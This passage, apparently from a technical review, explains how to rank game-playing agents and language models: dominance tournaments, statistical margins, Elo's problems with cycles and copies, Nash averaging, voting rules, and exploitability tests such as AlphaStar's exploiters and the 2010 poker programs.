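The list depends on the order in which the champions appear. If the rock-paper-scissors run had produced scissors, then rock, then paper, the list would be scissors and rock. Order matters even when there are no cycles. Five champions that appear from weakest to strongest produce five levels, but if the strongest appears first, there is only one level.

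A champion only has to beat the entries already on the list, so any champion left out may beat the last entry. Miconi and Channon describe the usual reply that such champions are "idiosyncratic strategies". Like a parasite adapted to one host, they can beat a superior opponent without being better in general. This may often be true. But in rock-paper-scissors, the same reasoning makes scissors the specialist when rock comes first and paper the specialist when scissors comes first, although the three moves are equally good.

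The reply also doesn't cover a specialist already on the list. Suppose the list has 15 entries and the third is an agent with one unusual trick. A new champion beats the other 14 by wide margins but loses to the third by 143 games to 145. The method leaves the new champion off the list, along with every later champion that has the same weakness. The developer may conclude that progress has stopped. Keeping a second list of champions that lost only one comparison would reveal such cases, but the developer would have to continue the comparisons after a champion's first loss.

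If a Condorcet winner exists among the champions of a run, it will be the last entry on the list, because it joins as soon as it appears and no later champion can beat it. The last entry may not be a Condorcet winner, but the evaluator can check by playing it against all the champions left off the list. With 500 generations and 15 levels, this takes at most 485 more comparisons.

When two populations play different roles, such as predators and prey, champions of the same population cannot play each other. Miconi and Channon describe a version for this case, in which a new champion must beat all the listed champions of the other population. In their own experiment, no sampled opponent could beat one champion from around generation 110, so no later sampled champion of the other population would have made the list. A developer using the list would see no further progress in that population,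 although it soon took the lead in the actual run.

Miconi and Channon also object that reducing a run to a series of dates discards a lot of information. The dates do not show, for instance, which abilities a population lost or when. They also leave out every member of the population except the champions, an omission that Bader-Natal and Pollack criticise in all champion-based methods.

Their most serious objection is that the list contains only agents from one run. Miconi argues that methods based on a run's own history cannot assess global progress. He and Channon point out that a dominance tournament could not have shown which of their champions with perfect records would do well against creatures from another run.

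Stanley and Miikkulainen's comparison between runs partly answers this objection. The last entries of the growing runs scored between 79.4% and 99.6% on the lists of other growing runs, so they were not strong only against their own relatives. But this was an extra test, and the dominance tournament does not include outside opponents. An agent at the end of the list may also still be easy to beat, since even very strong Go programs have lost to players who are weak by ordinary standards.

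### How many games a comparison needs

Every step of a dominance tournament relies on the right agent winning the comparison. If n games are independent and an agent's true win rate is p, its measured win rate will be within

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the true one about 95% of the time. Near 50%, this margin of error is roughly 0.98/√n. For a margin of two percentage points, n has to be (0.98/0.02)², or about 2,400 games. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

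The table gives the margin and the weaker agent's chance of winning the match for several match lengths. These figures hold if all games are independent and a coin toss decides a tied match.

| Games | Margin of error near 50% | Weaker agent wins if the stronger one's true win rate is 52% | Weaker agent wins if it is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 41% | 29% |
| 288 | 5.8 points | 25% | 4% |
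| 2,400 | 2 points | 2.5% | Almost never |
| 10,000 | 1 point | Almost never | Almost never |

An agent needs to win at least 161 of 288 games, or about 56%, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for its lead. The average margin between neighbouring levels in the robot duel meets this threshold, but a single result of 146 to 142 would not.

The more comparisons an agent has to win, the more likely it is to lose one by chance. Suppose a new champion would win 55% of its games against each of 15 listed agents. It has a 96% chance of winning any one comparison of 288 games, but only about a 50% chance of winning all 15 if the errors in the comparisons are independent. A dominance tournament with short matches will leave out many champions that belong on the list. With 2,400 games per comparison, this champion would almost certainly make the list.

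Short matches can also produce false cycles. If three agents are equally strong, each match between them is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles, so a cycle will appear a quarter of the time.

Çakman (2008), in *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players*, investigated this in backgammon, where dice add a lot of luck. Earlier researchers had reported cycles among the later champions of a backgammon experiment. Çakman saved 200 champions at regular intervals during a new run and played them all against each other. With 30 games per match, wins and losses were so mixed that the table seemed full of cycles. Matches of 200 games showed that early champions nearly always lost to later ones, although results among the last champions remained mixed.

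The late champions might have been cycling, or they might have been about equally good. To find out, Çakman played each champion against each of the previous two, with 10,000 games per match. In a cycle, each champion should clearly beat its immediate predecessor. Instead, the results were close to 50% against both opponents, and a search of the data turned up no cycles, even with margins of one or two percentage points. Çakman concluded that the cycles in the earlier experiment, which used at most eight games per evaluation, had been noise.

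This is good evidence against cycles among neighbouring champions. But the search covered only three consecutive champions at a time, so it could have missed a cycle among champions further apart. A cycle with margins below one point would be hard to detect even with 10,000 games.

If results are transitive, an evaluator should be able to rank agents with fewer matches, and Çakman tried three ways to do this. The first placed each new agent by binary search, playing it against the middle-ranked agent and then continuing in the upper or lower half of the ranking. This did worse than having every agent play every other, because one unlucky match can send an agent to the wrong half. Testing all the others against a single agent from the population also did worse. The only method that saved time was to play each new agent against the worst one in the population first and discard it if it lost.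 About half of all new agents were the worst in the population, so this avoided their remaining matches.

The number of games should depend on how close the agents are. If one agent wins 90 of the first 100, there is little reason to play another 2,300. But the evaluator should choose the stopping rule before the first game. Someone who checks the score after every game and stops as soon as one agent's lead is significant at the 5% level will declare a winner between two equal agents far more often than 5% of the time.

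### Sides, starting positions and draws

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck but not of an unfair match. Suppose agents A and B are equally strong, and whichever moves first wins 60% of the time. If A moves first in all 2,400 games, it will win about 60% of them, with a margin of error of two percentage points, purely because of the advantage of moving first. If the agents take turns moving first, each will win about half.

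Results for each side are worth reporting separately. An agent that wins 90% of its games when moving first and 20% when moving second has an overall win rate of 55%. An agent that wins 55% in both roles has the same overall rate but is the better choice for someone who needs an agent to move second.

Starting positions matter most when agents always respond to the same situation in the same way. If the game also has no random element, two such agents will play the same game every time they start from the same position. A thousand games then give no more information than one, or two if the agents switch sides. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore varied the food in the robot duel. They kept the nine pieces from training and added two more, each in one of 12 places. This gave 144 layouts, and playing each from both sides gave the 288 games.

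Some of these layouts favor one side, so switching sides matters here too. The two extra pieces also test whether a network can cope with rooms it has not seen in training. But the layouts all share nine pieces of food, so a network that does well on one will probably do well on many others. This makes the result less certain to hold for a completely different room than the formula for 288 independent games implies.

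Evaluators need a clear rule for counting draws. A robot duel can run out of time without a winner, so an agent might win 100 games, lose 90 and draw 98. It has won more games than its opponent, but not a majority of all 288. Counting each draw as half a win gives it 51.7%, which also puts it ahead. If most games are draws, the evaluator should look at the decisive games separately. For example, an agent that wins 130 of 2,400 games, loses 110 and draws the rest has won 54% of its 240 decisive games. The margin of error is more than six points, so this result doesn't establish which agent is better.

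A match with an even number of games can also end in a tie. Çakman avoided this in most of the backgammon experiments by playing an odd number of games per opponent. Individual games could not be drawn, so every such match had a winner. This helps when an algorithm requires a winner, but it does not make a result of six games to five more meaningful.

### Independent games

The margins above assume that each game provides new information. If games come in groups that share something, such as the cards or the starting position, their results tend to be similar. With n games in groups of m, the effective number of independent games is about

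n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where r is the correlation between the results of two games in the same group. For example, 2,400 games in groups of 100 with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about 220 independent games. The margin of error is then 6.6 points instead of two.

If r is close to one, an entire group of games gives little more information than a single game. Something like this happened in the 2016 poker competition, where the extra matches all repeated the same cards. Waugh wrote that the effective sample size between the top programs had been, in a sense, two.

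No one could have detected the problem from the number of hands. A member of the poker community noticed it, and the organisers played new matches, first between the top four programs and then between the top two. In the corrected run-off, Baby Tartanian8 came first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and this time the order was statistically significant. Waugh added an error message to the dealing program to prevent a repeat.

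Evaluators can guard against this kind of error by saving the cards or starting position of every game and counting how many are different. They can also average the results within each group and calculate the margin of error from these averages. If there are only two groups, it will then be clear that there is too little data to compare the agents.

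## Rating a population whose results form cycles

Direct matches produce a clear order only when the results are transitive. If agents beat each other in a cycle, an evaluator can still publish the full table of results, but most readers want one number per agent. The usual choice is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo designed it for chess players, and developers now also use it to rank game programs and language models.

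### What Elo ratings assume

Elo ratings predict the result between agents i and j from the difference between their ratings, r(i) and r(j):

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

Equal ratings predict 50%, a lead of 200 points predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%.

The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply. If one agent beats a second at odds of 3 to 1, and the second beats a third at 2 to 1, then the first should beat the third at 6 to 1. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. Each move beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every pair although every result is certain.

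Elo can also fail to fit results that do not form a cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent X that beats Y 55% of the time and Z 90% of the time, while Y beats Z 52% of the time. Under Elo, the two narrow results imply that X should beat Z only about 57% of the time, so no set of ratings can match all three results. The best fit predicts 78% for X against Z, which is too low, and overestimates X's chances against Y.

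In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove that Elo ratings fit a table of results best when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair plays the same number of games, an agent with a higher rating has more predicted wins, because its predicted results are better against every opponent. It must therefore also have more actual wins, so Elo ranks the agents in exactly the order of their total wins.

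Elo also has the same flaw as the win count. In the earlier example with eight weak agents, B beat A in 60% of their games, but A had more wins overall because it beat the weak agents more often. Elo rates A about 131 points above B and predicts that A will win 68% of their games.

### A second scissors

Adding a copy of one agent can change the ratings of all the others. Suppose a pool contains rock, paper and scissors, a tie counts as half a win, and someone enters a second scissors.

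| Agent | Win rate with one scissors | Win rate with two | Elo with one scissors | Elo with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% | 0 | +92 |
| Scissors (each) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 33% | 0 | −92 |

Rock now looks like the best player, although no agent has learned anything. Elo predicts that rock will win 74% of its games against paper, but rock loses all of them.

A rating method without this problem is called clone-invariant. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this to mean that when someone adds a copy of an agent, the copy gets the same rating as the original and all other ratings stay the same. Neither the average win rate nor Elo is clone-invariant.

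Pools of language models can contain near-copies too, because companies release several models from one family. Copies can distort ratings even when they aren't part of a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues added ten copies of Y to their example, and Elo's predicted win rate for X against Z fell to about 63%, although X still won 90% of those games. X and Z both score close to 50% against Y, so adding copies of Y brings the ratings of X and Z closer together.

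### Nash averaging

As a remedy, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging. It still averages each agent's results, but it calculates how much each opponent should count:

1. Convert every win rate p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 4.6, and 1% becomes −4.6.
2. Treat the table as a game for two players. Each player picks an agent, or a random mix of agents, and receives the log odds of that choice against the other player's choice.
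3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a mix that no other choice beats on average.
4. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
5. Rate each agent by its average log odds against this mix.

For the pool with two scissors, assume that the winning move wins 99% of the time. Write r and p for the weights of rock and paper, and s for the combined weight of the two scissors. The average log odds against the mix are then

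Rock: 4.6 · (s − p)

Paper: 4.6 · (r − s)

Scissors: 4.6 · (p − r)

In an equilibrium, none of these can be above zero, so s ≤ p, p ≤ r and r ≤ s, which is possible only if all three are one third. The maximum-entropy rule splits the scissors' third equally between the two scissors agents, giving each one sixth. All the log odds are then zero, so the four agents have equal ratings, as the three did before the copy was added.

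Nash averaging also corrects the ranking in the example with the weak agents. B beats every other agent, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on B. B's rating is 0, A's is −0.41, and each weak agent's is −1.39, no matter how many weak agents there are. The equilibrium puts all its weight on any Condorcet winner, so the other agents' ratings depend only on their results against that winner.

Nash averaging can hide large differences between agents. In the previous section's example, agent C beat each of ten others 51% of the time, and one of the ten, D, beat the remaining nine 99% of the time. Nash averaging gives D and those nine agents the same rating, −0.04, because each of them wins 49% of its games against C.

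A tiny change in the results can also make the ratings jump. Suppose E beats G 60% of the time, F beats G 90% of the time, and E and F are almost equal. If E wins 50.1% of its games against F, E gets all the weight and G's rating is −0.41. If F wins 50.1% instead, F gets all the weight and G's rating drops to −2.20. No test of realistic size could show which of the two is ahead. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges that the equilibrium can change abruptly and guarantees only that the old mix stays nearly unbeatable after a small change in the results.

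The method also works for agents that perform separate tasks. One player picks agents, and the other picks the tasks that are hardest for them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applies this to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first with the best programs, which suggests that the programs' apparent lead over people came from a collection with many games that suited them. However, all agents with weight in the equilibrium tie by construction, so the human could have earned this place on a few games that the programs of the time found hard.

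Lanctot and colleagues raise three objections to Nash averaging:

- It needs scores that are comparable from one task to another.
- It can discard most of the tasks, because it looks for the hardest ones.
- It can be very sensitive to which agents are in the pool.

They also note that an evaluator may want some tasks to count more than others. A method that ignores copies of a task does not allow this.

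### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat evaluation as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. When agents play each other directly, each game can be a voter. Because the rule uses only rankings, tasks can have different scales, and the evaluator decides how many votes each task gets.

Their example is a pentathlon with three agents. Agent 3 beats each of the others in three of the five events, and agent 1 beats agent 2 in four. Agent 3 is therefore the Condorcet winner. But agents 1 and 3 each beat an opponent six times in total, so Elo rates them equally.

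Which voting rule to use depends on the properties that matter to the evaluator. The table covers three of them.

| Voting rule | A Condorcet winner always comes first | Near-copies do not change the ranking | If two sets of tasks agree on the winner, so does the combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (number of opponents beaten) | Yes | No | No |
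| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule has the Condorcet property if it picks an agent that beats every other agent head to head whenever one exists. No rule that always names a definite winner can have this property and also guarantee that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks wins on them combined. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by giving each agent a probability of being picked. They are solutions to nearly the same game as Nash averaging, but the payoffs are differences in votes instead of log odds.

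To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove every agent with a positive probability and solve the game again for the rest. This also helps with the two problem cases above. After C is removed, D beats every remaining agent and ranks second. G ranks third whether E or F is slightly ahead. In the pool with two scissors, all four agents are removed in the first round, which shows the evaluator that they form a cycle.

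In tests on game-playing agents, language models and people, voting predicted outcomes in a complex seven-player game better than Elo did. Its main drawback, as Marris and colleagues point out, is that rankings discard the size of each difference. An agent that leads a task by one point gets the same vote as one that leads by a thousand.

### Language models and the prompts that test them

On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two language models, and pick the better one. The site then rates the models with an Elo-type system. Anyone can submit the same prompt repeatedly, so the set of prompts can contain copies too.

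In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers trying to raise such ratings. Each simulated model had a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mix of them. In every round, a developer added whichever new model would get the highest rating.

Over 32 runs, Elo made the models more and more specialised in the skills that the first prompts tested most. This happened because improving a heavily tested skill raises a model's average advantage more. If half the prompts' weight is on coding and a fifth is on writing, one extra point in coding raises the average advantage by 0.5, and one extra point in writing by only 0.2. The effect was stronger when the simulation also added new prompts that best separated the existing models, as some benchmarks do. Equilibrium-based ratings preserved the variety of skills.

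The simulated developers' only goal was a high rating, so the experiment can't show how much Elo has shaped real models. Liu and colleagues chose a simulation because Elo's influence can't be separated from developers' other motives in real data.

Including the prompts turns the evaluation into a game with three players, where two pick models and the third picks a prompt. Such games can have several equilibria that lead to different ratings. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and nothing in the game favours one over the other.

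Choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy does not always solve this, because ordinary entropy counts copies as separate options. Suppose two agents with different styles tie exactly, and any mix of them is an equilibrium. The maximum-entropy mix gives each agent half the weight. If one agent is then copied, each of the three gets a third, so the copied style has two thirds of the weight. (This did not happen with the two scissors, because the equilibrium conditions had already fixed their total weight.) Liu and colleagues therefore designed a measure of entropy that accounts for copies.

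Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose a single equilibrium. Their deviation ratings use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which one can picture as a coordinator who randomly draws a combination of choices and tells each player what to do. It is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making the same choice. The rating of a choice is

rating = average payoff from always making this choice − average payoff from following the coordinator

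so it is never above zero.

The algorithm first picks the coordinator's plan that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It fixes the ratings that reach this limit, then repeats the process for the remaining choices. A copy adds an identical number to the list, so the maximum does not change. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique, and are clone-invariant for any number of players. They note that no general measure of a good rating exists, so researchers compare methods by their properties. The proofs do not show that deviation ratings predict new results better than other methods do.

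### Ratings for each context

With language models, cycles can come from disagreement among judges. Suppose one judge ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The better model can also depend on the prompt, so a single ranking may hide variation across both judges and prompts.

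*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called NashEval. For each prompt or task, NashEval learns to predict a mix of agents that no other mix would beat in a vote. It also corrects for voters seeing only some of the agents in each context.

In a simulation with a single voter, whose preferences could not form a cycle, NashEval did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same assumption as Elo. With three or five voters, NashEval did better. Ma and colleagues then used two larger datasets with three judges each. One contained ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, and the other contained five simulated driving agents in 256 settings.

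The table shows the average exploitability of the recommended mix. Exploitability here is the lead in votes that the best opposing choice would have over the mix, so lower values are better.

| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| One mix for all contexts, cycles allowed (maximal lottery) | 0.423 | 0.105 |
| Separate ratings for each context, no cycles (corrected Bradley–Terry) | 0.395 | 0.099 |
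| Separate mix for each context, cycles allowed (NashEval) | 0.380 | 0.066 |

Allowing for cycles produced most of the gain for the driving agents but added only 0.015 for the language models, where separate ratings for each prompt brought a larger gain. At an exploitability of 0.38, the best opposing choice would win the vote by about 69% to 31%, which is far from an equilibrium.

Ma and colleagues write that their method, NashEval, beat all its rivals in direct comparisons. Their results contain one exception, an uncorrected Bradley–Terry model that beat NashEval by 0.014 on the language-model data. That model was easier to exploit than NashEval, at 0.401, so which of the two is better depends on the criterion.

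### Simple ratings in practice

Large evaluations still mostly use simple ratings. In Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, language models play each other in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 147,015 matches between 39 models, giving each game the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. With that gap, Carbon is predicted to win about 59% of their matches.

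Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking assumes a single transitive strength and depends on the pool of models and games. A single rating can hide differences between games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings, but Opus 5 beat Sol in all the board games except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82. The overall ranking was still fairly stable, as six other ways of combining the results kept at least four of the top five models in place.

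The assumption that each model has a single strength also determines which matches are played. A scheduler stops adding matches between two models once their fitted ratings leave little doubt about which is stronger. This cut the number of matches by about 62%. Pairs within 40 points of each other played nearly all their planned matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5% of theirs, or about six out of 40 in most games. If a low-rated model is unusually strong against one of the leaders, six matches may not reveal it.

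To check the scheduler, Plomecka and colleagues replayed an earlier chess tournament between 18 models. The scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and found the same top five every time. They also ran simulations in which each model had one true strength. These simulations show that the scheduler works when results are transitive, but they don't test it on cycles.

The best recent evidence in Elo's favour has a similar limit. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for choosing which agents and tasks to test next. Elo reliably reduced ranking errors, despite its known flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method that would rank a Condorcet winner first, did about equally well on artificial data and significantly better on real Atari results. But the artificial data consisted of random variations on one correct ranking, so a true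 order always existed. Someone who expects such an order and has a limited number of games has good reason to start with Elo.

Other researchers prefer the plain win rate. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), language models write programs that play games such as chess and Texas hold'em, and revise them after each tournament. The paper compared Elo with the average win rate over 100 hold'em games between six players. The Elo ratings fluctuated, while the win rates stabilized.

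The zigzags came from updating the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted result)

With K = 32, a win against an equal opponent adds 16 Elo points no matter how many games the agent has played, whereas after 100 games a single result changes an average win rate by less than one percentage point. Fitting Elo to all the games at once, as Game Arena does with its equivalent model, makes the ratings independent of the order of the games. The comparison therefore counts against updating after each game, but it doesn't show that the average win rate handles cycles or copies any better.

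The average win rate is easy to interpret in CATArena because each final score covers the same fixed field of every program from every round. But some of those programs are near-copies of others. In hold'em, Fu and colleagues found several cases in which a second-round program chose the same actions as a first-round program in all the test positions.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* by measuring each agent's win rate against one fixed opponent per board game. In their preliminary tests, the Elo ratings of unchanged agents had varied significantly with the set of agents in the pool, though they give no figures. Copies of other agents cannot affect a win rate against a single opponent, but that win rate also can't reveal a cycle, and it depends entirely on the choice of opponent.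 Ota and colleagues also played some direct matches, and their agent won every game of full-size Go against an AlphaZero agent trained with the same budget.

### How common cycles are

The importance of the rating method depends on how often cycles occur. Lanctot and colleagues cite studies that found cycles among Go programs and in the results of human chess players. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* tests Elo on one of the Go cycles, which involves Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. One version has a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other has a policy network, which suggests moves.

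| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension called multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent a rating r and two further numbers, u and v. The predicted log odds are

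r(i) − r(j) + u(i) · v(j) − v(i) · u(j)

The last two terms can represent a cycle, so the method can predict who wins each match in one. For example, rock, paper and scissors can sit at equal distances around a circle, with u and v as their coordinates, and each beats the next. A closer fit to the same results is expected because the method uses extra numbers, and it is not clone-invariant.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), the broadest study that Lanctot and colleagues cite, describes large parts of such games as "extremely non-transitive". The height of the spinning top stands for playing strength, and its width for the number of cycles at that strength. The top is widest in the middle, so cycles should be most common among average players and rarer among the best. If so, a method that can handle cycles matters more for a pool of half-trained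 agents than for a pool of experts.

Bertrand and colleagues (2023) show that Elo's predictions can be wrong even when results are transitive, as with X, Y and Z, so a wrong prediction does not prove that there is a cycle. Short matches can also produce false cycles, as in the backgammon experiment.

An evaluator with a full table of results can compare each measured win rate with Elo's prediction. With 100 games per pair, differences of up to about ten percentage points are within the margin of error. Even if Elo's assumptions hold, about 37 of the 741 pairs in a pool of 39 agents will differ by more than that by chance. The evaluator should therefore confirm any suspected cycle with new games.

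## Testing the worst case

An agent can have the highest win count in its pool, or beat every other agent in it head to head, and still lose almost every game to an opponent outside the pool. The win count combines results against all opponents, so one very bad matchup barely lowers it. If an agent wins 90% of its games against 99 opponents and none against the hundredth, it still wins 89% overall. A head-to-head win covers only one opponent. To find out how hard an agent is to beat, an evaluator has to search for the opponent that does best against it.

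### The lowest win rate against known opponents

The easiest way to start is to find the agent's lowest win rate in an existing table of results. Suppose two agents have played the same ten opponents. The first wins 95% of its games against nine of them and 10% against the tenth, for an average of 86.5%. The second wins 70% against each. If opponents can choose their strategy, they will use the tenth opponent's strategy against the first agent, so the second agent is safer despite its lower average.

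The lowest of many measured win rates is usually below the true rate, just as the top scorer's is usually above it. If an agent's true win rate is 50% against each of 30 opponents, and it plays 100 games against each, its worst result will be about 40%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst match with new games.

DeepMind used this kind of test in 2019 on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training opponents in a simplified setup with one map. They rated the resulting agents against a separate set of test opponents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training.

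| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally often | 1143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, mainly the hardest | 1273 | About 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play and the half-and-half mix are only 21 Elo points apart. But agents trained by plain self-play typically lost more often than they won against at least one of their own ancestors, which the rating doesn't show.

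The last column would be just as misleading on its own. The agent that trained equally often against all past versions had a lowest win rate of about 70%, but the worst Elo rating of the four. A weak agent can easily beat its ancestors if they were even weaker. Lowest win rates are comparable between agents only if the agents face the same opponents.

AlphaStar's training favors the hardest past versions by picking each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵏ, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and k is an adjustable exponent. With k = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because an agent that trains equally against all past versions can ignore a rare but strong counter-strategy, which hardly affects its average win rate.

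### AlphaStar's exploiters

Known opponents reveal only the weaknesses they happen to exploit. AlphaStar's full training therefore included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in others. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained alongside three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The league was the growing collection of all their saved versions, which reached almost 900 players.

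Main exploiters train against the main agents. Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of its games, or reaches its time limit, the system saves a copy and resets the original to a starting point learned from human games. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. The main agents then play against the saved exploiters in training and can learn to counter them.

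To compare whole leagues, Vinyals and colleagues used relative population performance. Imagine a game in which one player picks an agent from league A, the other picks one from league B, and the two agents play a match. Both players may choose at random with whatever probabilities they like. If p and q are the players' equilibrium mixes, relative population performance is league A's expected win rate:

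RPP = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) · P(i beats j) · q(j)

Suppose league A contains only rock and paper, while league B contains rock, paper and scissors. Counting a tie as half a win, both of A's agents score 50% against an equal mix of B's agents. But if B plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, rock and paper each score only 33%. A can guarantee that score by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, so its relative population performance is 33%. Adding scissors to A would raise this to 50%, while adding ten more copies of rock would not change it.

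| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The rise from 6% to 62% does not prove that the main agents became harder to exploit, because the league also includes the exploiters. A league of specialists can score well on this measure even if each specialist is easy to beat, since the equilibrium mix can combine them. Many of AlphaStar's exploiters were such specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million three-way cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

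The Elo ratings are better evidence, because they describe the main agents on their own. However, the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters, which may have favored main agents that had trained against similar ones. The main agents of the full system also improved against agents that followed 17 hand-picked strategies and took no part in training. Over the same period, the main exploiters did worse against them. Together, these results make it likely that the main agents did become more robust.

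The final version of AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played only 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that such games don't directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to an agent is the strategy with the highest average result against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, exploitability is

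ε(agent) = v − u(agent, best response)

Here u is the agent's average result against its best response, and v is the average result a perfect player could guarantee. If the players alternate roles, v is zero, and exploitability is the agent's average loss against that best response.

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The three pure strategies score as follows against it:

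Always rock: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

Always paper: 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

Always scissors: 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every game, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per game. A player that always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, because paper beats it every time. A player that picks each of the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

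If the pool consists mostly of scissors players, the player that always picks rock will have an excellent win count. In a direct match with the equal-chances player, it will win a third of the games, lose a third and tie the rest. The match looks even, although the rock player is as exploitable as possible and the equal-chances player can't be exploited.

### The poker programs of 2010

In poker, the best response has to decide what to do with each hand it might hold without seeing the agent's cards. A computer that knows the agent's complete strategy can work this out in three steps:

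1. For every hand the agent might hold, calculate how likely it was to play as it has so far.
2. At each possible end of the game, calculate the responder's average winnings against the agent's possible hands, weighted by these probabilities.
3. Work backward from there. Where the responder chooses, keep the action with the highest average. Where the agent acts or new cards appear, add up the weighted results.

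Two-player limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. Visiting each one once would take ten years, even at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues grouped the states by what both players can see, so that they could use the probabilities from step 1 for all of the responder's hands at once. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. With further shortcuts and 72 processors, the calculation took just over a day per program.

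The table compares the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition with their limit hold'em placings, as listed by the Computer Poker Research Group. Exploitability is in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | 135 | −3 | Third in the run-off |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | 141 | −1 | Second on total bankroll |
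| GGValuta | 237 | −7 | Second in the run-off |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | First in the run-off |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 | Outside the top three |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 | First on total bankroll |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 | Outside the top three |

The top three programs in the run-off finished in reverse order of robustness. Hyperborean lost only three thousandths per hand to Rockhopper, but a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO won the bankroll event although it was the second most exploitable program in the table. Johanson and colleagues explain this weakness as a tradeoff for better results against weak opponents.

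No entrant in the competition was close to a best response, so the programs lost little through their weaknesses. Those weaknesses were large by human standards. Professionals aim to win at least 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while even the least exploitable program could lose 135. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent could win this much without knowing the complete strategy in advance.

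Developers also have to measure exploitability in the full game. Most of these programs learned their strategies in a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical. As training went on, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in full poker it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. A developer who measured it only in the simplified game would have kept training for too long.

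### Why a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound

Exact calculation is impossible in most games of interest. Researchers instead train or program an exploiter and measure how much it wins. No exploiter e can do better on average than the best response, so

u(e, agent) ≤ u(best response, agent)

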